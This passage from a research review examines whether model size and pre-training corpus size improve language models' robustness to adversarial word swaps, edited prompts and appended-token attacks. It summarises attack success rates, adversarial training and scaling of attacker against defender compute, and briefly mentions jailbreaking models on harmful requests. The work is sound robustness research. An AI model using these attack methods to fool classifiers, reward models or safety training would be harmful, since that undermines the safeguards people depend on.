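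## Whether larger models are more robust

The claim that larger models are more robust can mean that they get more altered examples right, that they lose less accuracy when examples are altered, or that an attacker needs more computation to fool them. Larger models usually get more altered examples right, partly because they are more accurate on examples of every kind. Whether they also lose less accuracy depends on the task and the attack, and several model families show no steady trend with size. Attacks on larger models take more computation, but sometimes only because larger models take more computation to run.

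The size comparisons so far have given mixed results. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones on HANS but not on PAWS. BERT large lost at least as much accuracy as BERT base on most new sources. The GPT-3 series improved steadily with size on HellaSwag but not on ANLI. The model families below come in up to ten sizes, and in most families the models differ in little besides size.

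### Word swaps against T5, OPT and Llama

In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned five sizes of T5, six of OPT and two of Llama on five datasets. They attacked each model with edits made for that model. Their attack swaps words for similar ones, as TextFooler does, but also uses the model's gradients, which measure how a small change to each word's representation would affect the model's error. The table gives accuracy under attack.

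| Dataset | T5, 60 million | T5, 220 million | T5, 770 million | T5, 3 billion | T5, 11 billion | OPT, 125 million | OPT, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (topics) | 39.7 | 40.8 | 74.8 | 86.1 | 88.2 | 65.1 | 79.1 |
| AG News (topics) | 36.1 | 53.7 | 66.0 | 72.7 | 78.0 | 60.4 | 77.5 |
| IMDb (sentiment) | 12.6 | 4.4 | 15.4 | 32.6 | 49.0 | 66.4 | 80.2 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 24.2 | 12.3 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 22.5 | 74.1 | 78.7 |
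| MRPC (paraphrase) | 3.3 | 6.3 | 19.9 | 10.7 | 7.1 | 65.0 | 81.8 |

For the largest T5 on IMDb, Yang and colleagues report 31.0% in one table and 49.0% in another, and the lower figure seems to belong to a different model. On AG News they report 84.7% for the largest T5, which is 100% minus the attack success rate. That success rate implies an accuracy of 78.0%.

T5 improved greatly with size on the two topic datasets and on IMDb. On SST-2, its accuracy fell as the model grew to 770 million parameters and then recovered at larger sizes, while on MRPC it rose and then fell. OPT's largest model beat its smallest on all five datasets, although on SST-2 the 13-billion-parameter version scored 8 points below the 6.7-billion one. The two Llama models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, were within 4 points of each other on every dataset, and each did better on some of them.

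Accuracy under attack can rise with model size because the robustness gap shrinks or because standard accuracy rises. T5 scored 98–99% on unedited DBpedia examples at every size, so nearly all of its improvement under attack came from a smaller gap, which shrank from 58 points to 11. OPT gained 14 points under attack on DBpedia, 9 of which came from a rise in standard accuracy from 90.3% to 99.2%. Its gap shrank only from 25 points to 20, and on SST-2 its gap grew from 14 points to 18.

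Model family often mattered more than size. The smallest OPT beat the largest T5 on IMDb, SST-2 and MRPC, with a 58-point lead on MRPC. Yang and colleagues conclude that models built only to predict the next token, such as OPT, withstand word swaps better than T5, which processes the input with one network and generates the answer with another. But their attack replaced 7–20% of the words in T5's texts and only 3–9% in OPT's, so the attack may have searched less effectively against OPT. Adding a classification layer to the smallest OPT, so that it no longer had to generate its answer as a word, made the model better suited to the attack and raised the attack's success rate on IMDb from 23% to 32%, although the model's size hadn't changed.

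Some of the edits probably also changed the correct answer. In one MRPC example, the attack replaced "culvert" with "drains" in one sentence and "septic" in the other. It is unclear whether a model should still call these sentences paraphrases, and Yang and colleagues report no human validation. T5's very low MRPC scores are therefore weaker evidence about its robustness than its scores on news topics, where a few odd words rarely change the subject of an article.

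### GPT-2 and the case against size

In one experiment, accuracy under attack fell as models grew. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned models to detect hate speech, political bias and gender bias. Under a gradient-guided word-swap attack called A2T, GPT-2's accuracy on hate speech was 50.4% with 117 million parameters, 47.5% with 345 million and 45.2% with 762 million. Over the same increase in size, its accuracy on unedited text rose slightly, from 73.9% to 76.3%.

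This is weak evidence that larger models are less robust. Turbal and colleagues also ran the same attack on the same dataset after training the models differently, and the three models scored 49.0%, 54.5% and 51.3%. The figures from the first experiment are also slightly inconsistent. The accuracies of the two larger models imply attack success rates of 37.1% and 40.8%, but the reported rates are 34.9% and 37.3%.

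Attack success rates, averaged over all three datasets and two attacks (TextFooler and A2T), show no trend with model size. After ordinary fine-tuning, the attacks succeeded 43.9%, 40.5% and 44.2% of the time against the three sizes of GPT-2. They succeeded 46.5% of the time against BERT base and 49.2% against BERT large, and 41.5% and 40.6% against the two sizes of RoBERTa.

Larger models did seem to lose less robustness when they moved between related tasks. Turbal and colleagues trained each model on one kind of bias before fine-tuning it on a small sample of another. This extra training often raised accuracy but usually made the model easier to attack. The attack success rate rose in 11 of 12 comparisons for BERT base and 9 for BERT large, in 12 for RoBERTa base and 8 for RoBERTa large, and in 10, 11 and 6 for the three GPT-2 models, from smallest to largest.

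### Edited instructions and exam questions

An attacker can also edit the instruction in a prompt instead of the example. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this with seven attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, on tasks from sentiment analysis to translation, and measured the relative drop in performance.

| Model | Parameters | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 large | 0.8 billion | 13% |
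| Vicuna | 13 billion | 69% |
| Llama 2 chat | 13 billion | 51% |
| Flan-UL2 | 20 billion | 8% |
| ChatGPT | Not disclosed | 18% |
| GPT-4 | Not disclosed | 8% |

Model size and robustness are not clearly related across these families. Flan-T5 large is the smallest model with a known size, and its scores fell far less than those of the two models with 13 billion parameters. But the largest drops are hard to interpret. Vicuna scored only 21% on SST-2 before any edit, where guessing would give about 50%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer.

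Zhu and colleagues compared three models from the Llama 2 family, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and found that the larger ones were usually more robust to edited instructions.

Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, using 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They edited the questions to fool a target model, then tested smaller models from the same family on the edited questions. The figures below are for BAE, a word-level attack.

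| Llama 3.2 model | Original questions | Edits made against the 11-billion model | Edits made against the 3-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 45% | 42% | 40% |
| 3 billion | 59% | 51% | 42% |
| 11 billion | 69% | 52% | – |

Dubrovsky and colleagues suggest that larger models may be disproportionately sensitive to some edits, but the largest model was the target in every comparison. The 3-billion-parameter model lost 17 points on edits made against itself, as did the 11-billion-parameter model. The smaller model lost only 8 points on edits made against the larger one, so the loss depended on which model the edits targeted.

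In a second version of the experiment, the program searched for edits that fooled the target model but not the others. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 60% and the 11-billion-parameter model 59%. A search that favours edits on which the smaller model succeeds tends to produce this result whatever the effect of size. A one-point difference on 285 questions is also too small to be meaningful.

### Nineteen fine-tuned models on 101 tests

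*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, whose best scores on several challenge sets appeared in the previous section, is the broadest comparison of model sizes. It collects the pairs of training and test sets used to study robustness in 177 papers from 2020 to 2022, keeps 101 of those pairs, and fine-tunes 19 models on the training sets with three random seeds each. The models are versions of RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-2, OPT and T5 with 60 million to 13 billion parameters.

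In 14 of the 101 pairs, the test set came from a new source and was no longer difficult, meaning that at least one model scored above 90% on the standard test and lost no more than 3 points on the new source. A small model did this in most of the 14 pairs, so these tests can no longer be used to detect a benefit from size.

Many of the other pairs still caused large drops, including almost all of those for paraphrase detection and for checking claims against evidence. No reading-comprehension model that scored above 90 F1 on the standard test kept a similar score on new sources. The best fine-tuned models reached 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6% on ANLI's three rounds. Models had improved since 2018 on AddSent's distracting sentences, where the best score was 84.1 F1, compared with 64 for BERT base.

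Better training data sometimes improved robustness when a larger model did not. When the researchers fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter T5 on WANLI, an inference dataset of higher quality than MNLI, it scored only 78.3% on WANLI's own test set but no longer did badly on any of the three HANS categories. After fine-tuning on the older inference datasets, no model of any size had scored above about 71% on two of those categories, subsequences and constituents.

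#### Simple tests of single abilities

The researchers also used CheckList, a method that tests one basic ability at a time, such as understanding negation, synonyms or the order of events. Some tests are easy examples with known answers. Others edit an example in a way that should either change the model's answer or leave it unchanged. There were 53 tests for duplicate questions.

All 19 models scored above 89% on the standard QQP test, but the smallest OPT model scored only 51% on CheckList, the lowest of the group. No model scored above 95% on even half of the individual CheckList tests. On seven of the tests, no model scored above 60%.

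Larger models generally did better on CheckList, but within each family the gains levelled off while scores were still poor. The two largest versions of T5 clearly beat the smaller ones, but the newer Llama 2 and Tülu 2, with 13 billion parameters, did no better than the 11-billion-parameter T5. On several tests, moving up one size lowered accuracy by 10 points. On many of the tests that models passed, every size in the family did about equally well, so size explains little of the success on those tests.

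#### Contrast sets with an 11-billion-parameter model

For contrast sets, the researchers mainly tested Flan-T5 11B, a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions, using a prompt with an instruction and eight worked examples. Its consistency was much higher than that of Gardner and colleagues' 2020 models on IMDb, ROPES, MC-TACO and Quoref (which tests whether a model can work out who or what a word refers to). Consistency was still low on every dataset except IMDb. On BoolQ and DROP, Flan-T5 did better than the 2020 models on the ordinary examples, without a matching gain in consistency.

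Having the model write out its reasoning before answering did not improve consistency on any dataset. Llama 2 and Tülu 2, though newer, were less consistent on average than Flan-T5. Flan-T5's instruction training included examples from nearly all of these datasets, and the comparison used only one size of Flan-T5, so the progress since 2020 may be due as much to training as to the extra parameters.

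### When the attack changes the right answer

High attack success rates at every model size can hide any robustness advantage that larger models have. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* argues that most of these rates are inflated. Its stricter measure counts an edit only if a trained detector does not flag it and the correct answer stays the same.

To check whether the edits had changed the right answers, the researchers had GPT-4 label 100 edited examples each from MNLI and AG News. Three of the five attacks had changed the right answer in about 40% of the MNLI examples, and BAE had changed it in more. On AG News the share was 11–32%. GPT-4 mislabeled an estimated 10–20% of examples, so these figures are approximate.

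If 40% of the edits in a test change the right answer, making a model larger could not bring the usual attack success rate much below 40%, because even a model that understood every sentence would change its answer in those cases. A larger model might even do worse on the test because it understands the edited sentences better.

The detector is a less convincing part of the argument. It was trained on TextFooler's edits, and on MNLI it caught 40–84% of the valid edits from other attacks, apart from BAE's, while wrongly flagging about 7% of ordinary examples. Even on DeepWordBug, which makes typos, the stricter measure lowered the success rate by about 52 points on MNLI and 20 on AG News. But none of these attacks tried to avoid detection. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for edits it misses, and would then succeed more often than the stricter measure suggests.

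### Pythia and Qwen2.5 classifiers

An attack that almost never changes the right answer gives a cleaner test of the effect of model size. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) used attacks that append a short string of tokens to a text and search for a string that changes the model's answer. For example, a spam email with ten odd tokens at the end is still spam. For two of the tasks, the construction guarantees that the right answer stays the same, and for the others the researchers checked a random sample by hand.

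The researchers fine-tuned two families of models as classifiers. The ten Pythia models have similar architectures and were pre-trained on the same text of about 300 billion tokens, so they differ in little except size. As classifiers, they have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 is a newer, stronger family, tested at sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

The models learned up to six tasks: detecting spam, classifying film reviews, comparing chatbot replies for helpfulness and for harmlessness, checking whether two passwords match, and deciding which of two words is longer. The smallest Pythia model was almost as accurate as the largest on spam (98% versus 99%) and equally accurate on passwords.

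Without any defensive training, the effect of size on Pythia depended on the task:

- On film reviews, the strongest of their attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest.
- On spam, it succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million.
- On word length, size made no visible difference.

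Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam, and the differences between sizes were smaller than for Pythia. Larger instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 were consistently harder to jailbreak on harmful requests, which Howe and colleagues attribute to safety training.

The Pythia models are probably the best evidence on the effect of size alone, since they share a corpus and a training procedure. Larger models were often more robust, but a model with fifty times as many parameters was sometimes easier to fool.

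### What adversarial training adds

Adversarial training improved robustness much more reliably than increasing model size did. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 of the altered texts, correctly labeled, to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

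Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer altered examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more computation overall, because each round uses more. A larger model is therefore the better choice when people have to write the adversarial examples, and a smaller one is better when a program can easily generate them.

Large models that started out more robust kept their lead as training went on but did not increase it.

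Real attackers may not use the attack a model was trained on, so Howe and colleagues also changed the attack after training. When they placed the added tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end, larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. When they put the tokens at the start, no model reliably kept its robustness, though they ran this test only once because it needed more compute.

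Larger models had no advantage in some other tests where models were trained against one attack and then faced another. Training against the strongest attack also protected models of all sizes about equally well against a weaker one. Training against random tokens helped small models more than large ones when they later faced the strongest attack, but small models had more room to improve because that attack had initially succeeded against them more than 95% of the time.

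### Harder to fool or only more expensive

The cost of an attack can rise with size even if the model is no harder to fool. Suppose that an attack needs $k$ search steps and that each step costs $c_N$ on a model with $N$ parameters. The total is

$$C = k \, c_N.$$

Every step of the attack runs the model, which takes compute roughly proportional to $N$. Attacking a model with 100 times as many parameters therefore takes about 100 times as much compute, even when $k$ stays the same. The larger model is more robust only if $k$ also rises.

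Attacks on larger Pythia models consistently needed more search steps to reach a given success rate. Attacks on Qwen2.5 needed similar numbers of steps across model sizes, so the larger models took more compute to attack but were not much harder to fool.

To compare sizes more fairly, Howe and colleagues divided the cost of an attack by the cost of pre-training the model. Pre-training cost is roughly proportional to $N$ times the number of training tokens $T$, so for a given attack

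$$\frac{C}{C_{\text{pre-training}}} \propto \frac{k}{T}.$$

Every Pythia model has the same $T$, so within that family the ratio mostly reflects $k$. In most combinations of model family, task and attack, larger models were harder to attack on this measure, and extra attack steps raised the attack's success rate more slowly.

More computation helped the attacker at every model size, with or without adversarial training, and success rates rose smoothly with the number of attack steps. A low success rate against a large model may therefore only mean that the attacker stopped early.

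The extra effort of attacking a larger model also protects it only if the attacker has to search for edits on that model. Zhu and colleagues took instructions that BERT-Attack had edited to fool Flan-T5 large, which has 0.8 billion parameters, and gave them to ChatGPT. Its performance fell by 18% on average, about half the 34% drop from edits made against ChatGPT itself. The effect varied widely between tasks and prompts, but an attacker who can try many edits on a small model needs only some of them to work on the larger one.

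#### Attacker against defender

Howe and colleagues also asked what happens when attacker and defender both gain computing power. For each size of Pythia, they measured how much computation an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate on spam after different amounts of adversarial training. The results roughly follow

$$A = a_N D^{s},$$

where $A$ is the attacker's computation, $D$ is the defender's, and $a_N$ depends on the size of the model. The exponent $s$ was below 1 at every size. If it were 0.5, for example, doubling the adversarial training would force the attacker to spend only 41% more. When both sides double their computation, the attacker gains.

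For a given amount of adversarial training, larger models took more compute to attack, which helped the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that a large enough model could take more compute to attack than to defend. This extrapolates beyond any model they tested, and they found that the defender does worse when the attack is unfamiliar. However, the defender has to train the model only once, while this kind of attacker has to search again for each new text.

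### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because they use different measures of robustness, which can conflict when standard accuracy rises with model size, as it often does. If the attack success rate is 20% at every size and standard accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, accuracy under attack rises from 64% to 76%, but the robustness gap widens from 16 points to 19. The three measures can't conflict in this way when standard accuracy is near its ceiling at every size, as on DBpedia for T5 or on spam for Pythia.

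An attack can't show whether size affects robustness if it is so strong that it fools models of every size, or so weak that it fools none. Howe and colleagues varied the strength of the attack between tasks to avoid both extremes. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked models that score texts, including reward models, which judge the answers of other language models during training. Their search tried 256 versions of a text at each of up to 512 steps, and they found that models could look misleadingly robust under a smaller search. They did not set out to compare sizes, but a small search would exaggerate the robustness of larger models wherever these take more steps to fool, as the larger Pythia models do.

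Studies also differ in whether they make new edits for each model. Zhu and colleagues used BERT-Attack to edit instructions. Edits made against Flan-T5 lowered Flan-T5 large's performance by 21%, while edits made against ChatGPT lowered it by only 5%. GPT-4's average drop of 8% comes entirely from edits made against ChatGPT, because attacking GPT-4 directly would have cost too much. The most expensive models are therefore the most likely to be tested on edits made against another model, which makes them look more robust than they are. The MMLU experiments have the opposite bias, because they always tested the largest model on edits made against it.

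Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, can also hide or mimic an effect of size. On IMDb, Yang and colleagues' attack succeeded more often against the instruction-tuned Flan-T5 than against ordinary T5 at four of the five sizes, with rates of 66% for Flan-T5 and 48% for T5 at 11 billion parameters. They suggest that the attack could find the important words more easily in Flan-T5's case because that model is better at recognising sentiment. When Zhu and colleagues edited the instructions instead, the chat versions of Llama 2 generally did better than the versions without instruction tuning. A comparison between an instruction-tuned model and a larger one without that training could therefore favour either model, depending on which part of the prompt the attacker edits.

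Many of the differences in robustness between model sizes may be due to chance. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), Howe, Zając and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models with different random seeds and from different checkpoints in the last 3% of pre-training. Changing the seed or checkpoint sometimes affected robustness more than doubling the model's size did, and occasionally more than a tenfold increase did. The explanation is probably the same as for the variation among the 100 runs of BERT on HANS.

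Yang and colleagues and Turbal and colleagues report a single figure for each model. T5's rise of nearly 50 points across five sizes on DBpedia is far too large to be chance variation between training runs, but the 5-point fall in GPT-2's accuracy on hate speech could easily be. Even Howe and colleagues' larger study, which used at least three fine-tuning seeds for most of its classifiers, had only one pre-training run for each size of Pythia, so a dip at one size may reflect that particular run.

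## Whether a larger or more varied pre-training corpus helps

More pre-training text probably makes a model more robust on some tasks, including inference and sentiment classification. The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa is poor evidence for this, because RoBERTa's developers changed the training recipe as well as the text. Models that differ mainly in how much text they trained on provide better evidence. Those models used at most a billion words, less than a third of BERT's corpus, so it remains unclear how much RoBERTa gained from ten times as much text as BERT.

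### Amount, variety and quality

One corpus can be better than another because it has more words, covers more kinds of text or contains less junk. Separating these effects takes a different experiment for each:

- **Amount.** Draw random samples of different sizes from one collection and train the same model on each. If every model gets the same number of updates, those with less text go over it more often.
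- **Variety.** Keep the number of words fixed and change the number of sources, or the number of ways in which the corpus expresses the same content.
- **Quality.** Keep the sources and the number of words fixed and change the filtering.

RoBERTa's corpus adds three kinds of text to BERT's: 63 million news articles from September 2016 to February 2019, web pages from links with at least three upvotes on Reddit (a crude filter for quality), and web text chosen to resemble the stories in a common-sense test called Winograd schemas. Liu and colleagues, who developed RoBERTa, note that their experiments "conflate increases in data size and diversity". Comparing GPT-3 models doesn't show the effect of either, because all eight sizes were trained on the same mix of text.

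### What RoBERTa's lead over BERT can show

The usual argument is that RoBERTa has nearly the same architecture as BERT but was trained on about ten times as much text and is more robust on most tests, so the extra text must have made it more robust. Tu and colleagues included RoBERTa in their experiments to study the effect of using more pre-training data. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the same comparison as evidence that larger and more diverse corpora can improve robustness.

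Liu and colleagues' own results suggest that the additional pre-training text contributed fairly little, at least on standard tests. The table splits the improvement from BERT large to RoBERTa large into three steps. SQuAD 2.0 is a version of SQuAD in which some questions have no answer in the passage.

| Step | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New recipe, BERT's text | +2.7 | +5.5 | +2.4 | +1.6 |
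| Ten times the text, same number of updates | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Five times as many updates | +0.6 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +0.8 |

RoBERTa's new training recipe accounts for 59–73% of the improvement and the extra text for 5–11%. The recipe includes more computation, because even the shortest RoBERTa run processed about three times as many sequences as BERT's training. Liu and colleagues tested some of the changes separately on a base-sized model, and none changed MNLI accuracy much. Choosing new hidden words on each pass lowered it by 0.3 points, and dropping the next-passage objective raised it by 0.7.

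The 5–11% may understate the value of the extra text. BERT's training made about 40 passes over its corpus. At RoBERTa's batch size, 500,000 updates would have made more than 600 passes over that corpus, compared with about 64 over the larger one. So much repetition might have made the long training less helpful, in which case part of the gain in the last row also depends on the extra text. If all of that gain does, the extra text accounts for 27–41% of the improvement, which is still less than the recipe accounts for.

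Robustness might depend more on the pre-training text than standard accuracy does, but Liu and colleagues ran these intermediate versions only on standard tests. HANS results for the version trained on BERT's 16 GB of text would be a much better test of the usual argument than a comparison of the two finished models.

Training choices other than the corpus can affect robustness. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pre-trained GPT-2-style models with 124 million and 354 million parameters. They kept the text, architecture and training budget the same and changed only the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. Models trained with the newer Muon predicted corrupted text better than those trained with Adam. BERT and RoBERTa both used Adam, but with different settings.

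Luck in pre-training is a less likely explanation for RoBERTa's lead, although BERT and RoBERTa are usually compared using one pre-training run each. *PolyPythias* (2025) pre-trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. Training went very similarly across seeds, apart from a few outliers, but the study did not test the models against attacks.

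The argument is strongest for RoBERTa base, which beat BERT large on HANS despite being much smaller. Size can't explain that lead, but RoBERTa's new pre-training recipe can, because the base model was trained with it too.

### Nonsense sentences evolved against BERT

An experiment with nonsense sentences seems to show a much larger advantage for RoBERTa. Di Giovanni and Brambilla (2020, *EFSG*) wrote a program that evolves strings of random words until a classifier accepts them. They applied it to CoLA, a test of whether a sentence is acceptable English, and to the paraphrase dataset MRPC.

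The program starts with a random string of words from the task's training examples and makes 5,000 copies, replacing one word at random in each. The classifier scores every copy, and higher-scoring copies are more likely to become parents of the next generation. Each word in a new string comes from one of two parents, and the program then replaces one word at random. After 125 generations, BERT base classified strings such as "round dog students loved the phrase over waffles arrived" as acceptable English with high confidence. For MRPC, the program kept one real sentence fixed and evolved the other for 250 generations, until BERT base classified the two as paraphrases.

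Di Giovanni and Brambilla evolved all these strings against BERT base and then gave them to other models:

| Model | CoLA strings misclassified | MRPC strings misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base, other fine-tuning runs | 99% | 97% |
| BERT large | 84% | 77% |
| RoBERTa base | 48% | 46% |
| BERT base, with evolved strings added to its fine-tuning data | 46% | 45% |

RoBERTa base made far fewer mistakes than BERT large, despite being much smaller. But BERT large has the same pre-training text, recipe and vocabulary as the model the program targeted, so it is more likely to share that model's weaknesses. The rounds of ANLI that targeted one of the two models have the same flaw.

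The advantage disappeared when Di Giovanni and Brambilla evolved new strings against each model separately. On CoLA, the strings evolved against RoBERTa base received higher scores than those evolved against any BERT model, so RoBERTa was the easiest to fool. On MRPC, the program found no string that fooled either RoBERTa base or BERT large with high confidence.

The last row of the table also shows that BERT base could match RoBERTa on these strings without more pre-training text. For MRPC, this partly reflects a new shortcut. The added pairs all contained the same sentence, so the model could learn to reject any pair containing it, and it improved less on pairs with other sentences.

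### The GloVe counterexample

In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, BERT lost less accuracy on new sources than most models built on GloVe's word vectors, even though GloVe's corpus was about 280 times as large.

GloVe gives each word a single vector, so "bank" has the same vector in sentences about rivers and sentences about money. A model that uses these vectors has to learn how words combine from its task's labelled examples, whereas BERT learns much of this in pre-training. The comparison therefore shows that a huge corpus isn't enough if the training method learns little from it, but more text might still help BERT.

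Variety can't explain BERT's advantage over GloVe either. GloVe's 840 billion tokens come from a web crawl, which covers more kinds of writing than BERT's books and Wikipedia articles. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that self-supervised training, which uses unlabelled data, may be part of the reason. But GloVe also learns from unlabelled text, so the difference would have to be what BERT learns to predict, or its architecture.

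### Models trained on 1 million to 1 billion words

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied the amount of text more directly in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They pre-trained RoBERTa-style models on samples of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, each with about the same proportions of Wikipedia articles and self-published books. For each sample, they trained 10 to 25 candidates and kept the three that best predicted unseen text. They also tested the published RoBERTa base, whose corpus they estimate at 30 billion words.

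They wanted to know which rule a model learns when its fine-tuning examples fit two rules equally well. A surface rule depends on something visible in the string, such as whether it contains "the". A linguistic rule depends on grammar, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". The test has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on each feature separately, to check that it can detect both.
2. Fine-tune it on examples in which the two features always occur together. "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase" has both features. "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase" has neither, because its "-ing" verb isn't the main verb.
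3. Test it on sentences with only one of the features, written from different templates.

The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic rule. If the model follows the linguistic rule on a share $p$ of the test sentences of each kind, and the surface rule on the rest, the score is

$$2p - 1,$$

which is 1 for a model that always follows the linguistic rule and −1 for one that always follows the surface rule.

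Warstadt and colleagues paired four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 tasks. They repeated the experiment after replacing a small share of the fine-tuning examples with counterexamples to the surface rule.

| Pre-training words | Counterexamples at which models switched to the linguistic rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
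| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa base) | Partly switched with none |

Without counterexamples, models pre-trained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface rule. Only RoBERTa base, pre-trained on 30 billion words, often preferred the linguistic rule, but it still used the surface rule much of the time. The preference therefore shifts somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words. BERT's corpus, at 3.3 billion words, is near the bottom of that range.

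This may explain how more pre-training text could help on HANS. Tu and colleagues count less than 0.2% of MNLI's training examples as clearly contradicting the word-overlap shortcut. The billion-word models switched rules when counterexamples made up about that share of their training data, so a larger corpus could plausibly affect whether a model learns from such rare examples. But the 20 tasks are much simpler than inference, and the exact percentages probably don't carry over.

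The results also depended on the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but relied heavily on whether a sentence was in title case. When the surface feature was the word "the", RoBERTa base usually preferred the linguistic rule.

The step from 1 billion to 30 billion words is the most interesting in the table but also the least controlled, because RoBERTa base trained on news and web pages as well as Wikipedia and books. Its corpus was therefore both larger and more varied. The steps up to 1 billion words are better controlled because the sources stay the same, although Warstadt and colleagues also varied model size between samples to avoid overfitting the smallest samples.

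#### Knowing grammar and using it

Most of the smaller models passed the first step of the test, so a lack of grammatical knowledge does not explain why they followed surface rules. The exceptions were models pre-trained on less than 100 million words, which did poorly on two of the four linguistic features.

In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) measured in more detail what the same models had learned. They trained simple classifiers to read features such as parts of speech from the models' internal representations. On average, pre-training on fewer than 20 million words gave 90% of the possible improvement. On a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, models pre-trained on 100 million words scored within 9 points of people, and further text added only 6 points.

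Standard language tasks needed far more text. On most of the five that Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues tried, scores rose fastest beyond 1 billion words and showed no clear sign of levelling off at 30 billion. These tasks don't measure robustness, but together with the experiments on surface rules, the results suggest that a model learns grammar from a fairly small corpus and needs a much larger one before it tends to rely on grammar over surface rules. That is consistent with BERT's results on HANS, which improved sharply once its fine-tuning data included examples like those in HANS.

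### Robustness at equal standard accuracy

More pre-training text also raises standard accuracy, and models with higher standard accuracy are usually more accurate on new sources too. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) compared models at the same standard accuracy to separate this effect from any additional gain in robustness. They took RoBERTa-style models from the same collection, pre-trained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens, and fine-tuned each one many times, varying the number of labelled examples. This gave a curve for each model that they could use to estimate its accuracy on new sources at any standard accuracy. A model with a higher curve has higher effective robustness.

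The same experiments measure sample efficiency, which is higher when a model needs fewer labelled examples to reach a given standard accuracy. A more sample-efficient model might be more robust, because it has seen fewer of the quirks in the training examples. The study covers 14 datasets across three tasks and compares five sizes of BERT.

| | Sample efficiency | Average effective robustness: inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
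|---|---|---|---|---|
| More pre-training text | Higher on all three tasks | Higher | Higher | About the same |
| Larger model | Higher on all three tasks | About the same | Higher | About the same |

Pre-training on more text improved average robustness on two of the three tasks, while using a larger model improved it on only one. This is the most direct evidence that more pre-training text makes language models of this kind more robust, as well as more accurate. Both changes raised sample efficiency on every task, so higher sample efficiency isn't a reliable sign of robustness.

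Some individual results differ from the averages. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, models with more pre-training text did better on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, even though their average on new question sets did not improve. Larger BERT models had lower effective robustness when they were trained on SST-2's single sentences and tested on IMDb's long reviews. Liu, Kumar and colleagues suggest that extra size doesn't help models handle texts much longer than those they trained on.

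Overlap between SQuAD and the pre-training data may partly explain the lack of improvement in question answering. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, and the larger pre-training samples contain more Wikipedia articles. Familiarity with those articles could raise a model's SQuAD score more than its scores on other sources, which would hide a gain in robustness. Liu, Kumar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

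Their largest corpus is also much smaller than BERT's, let alone RoBERTa's, and the benefit may shrink or grow beyond a billion tokens. Studies of much larger models usually can't separate the effect of more text from that of longer training. For example, by the time Madaan and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model began to improve on ANLI, it had processed more text and received many more updates.

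### Changing variety alone

In ordinary corpora, variety tends to grow with size, so their effects are hard to separate. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, avoided this problem by generating artificial text. Each sequence combined one of 100 "facts" (fixed pairs of symbols) with a background that followed one of ten templates. They controlled variety by having each fact appear in between one and nine of the templates during training. They then gave small transformers the first half of a fact in a template where the models had never seen that fact. This is roughly like teaching a model a fact in one phrasing and testing it in another.

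All the models eventually recalled the facts in familiar templates. In unfamiliar ones, the results depended on variety and training time:

- With very little variety, some models never learned to recall the facts, however long they trained. This happened with some kinds of template and not with others.
- With a lot of variety, models learned more slowly but ended up doing better.
- When training time was short, a medium amount of variety worked best.

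The models that failed were capable of learning the facts properly, but the low variety of their training text led them to a worse solution. When Behnia and colleagues transplanted the layers that represent input and output symbols from a model trained on varied text, the rest of the network could learn to generalise from the less varied text.

These networks have four layers and the artificial background uses only three symbols, so the result shows what variety can do but doesn't estimate its effect on BERT. It may help explain RoBERTa's results, where the extra text added little at first and the longer training that followed added more. We would expect this pattern if varied text takes longer to help, but longer training often helps even without more varied text.

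#### Variety after pre-training

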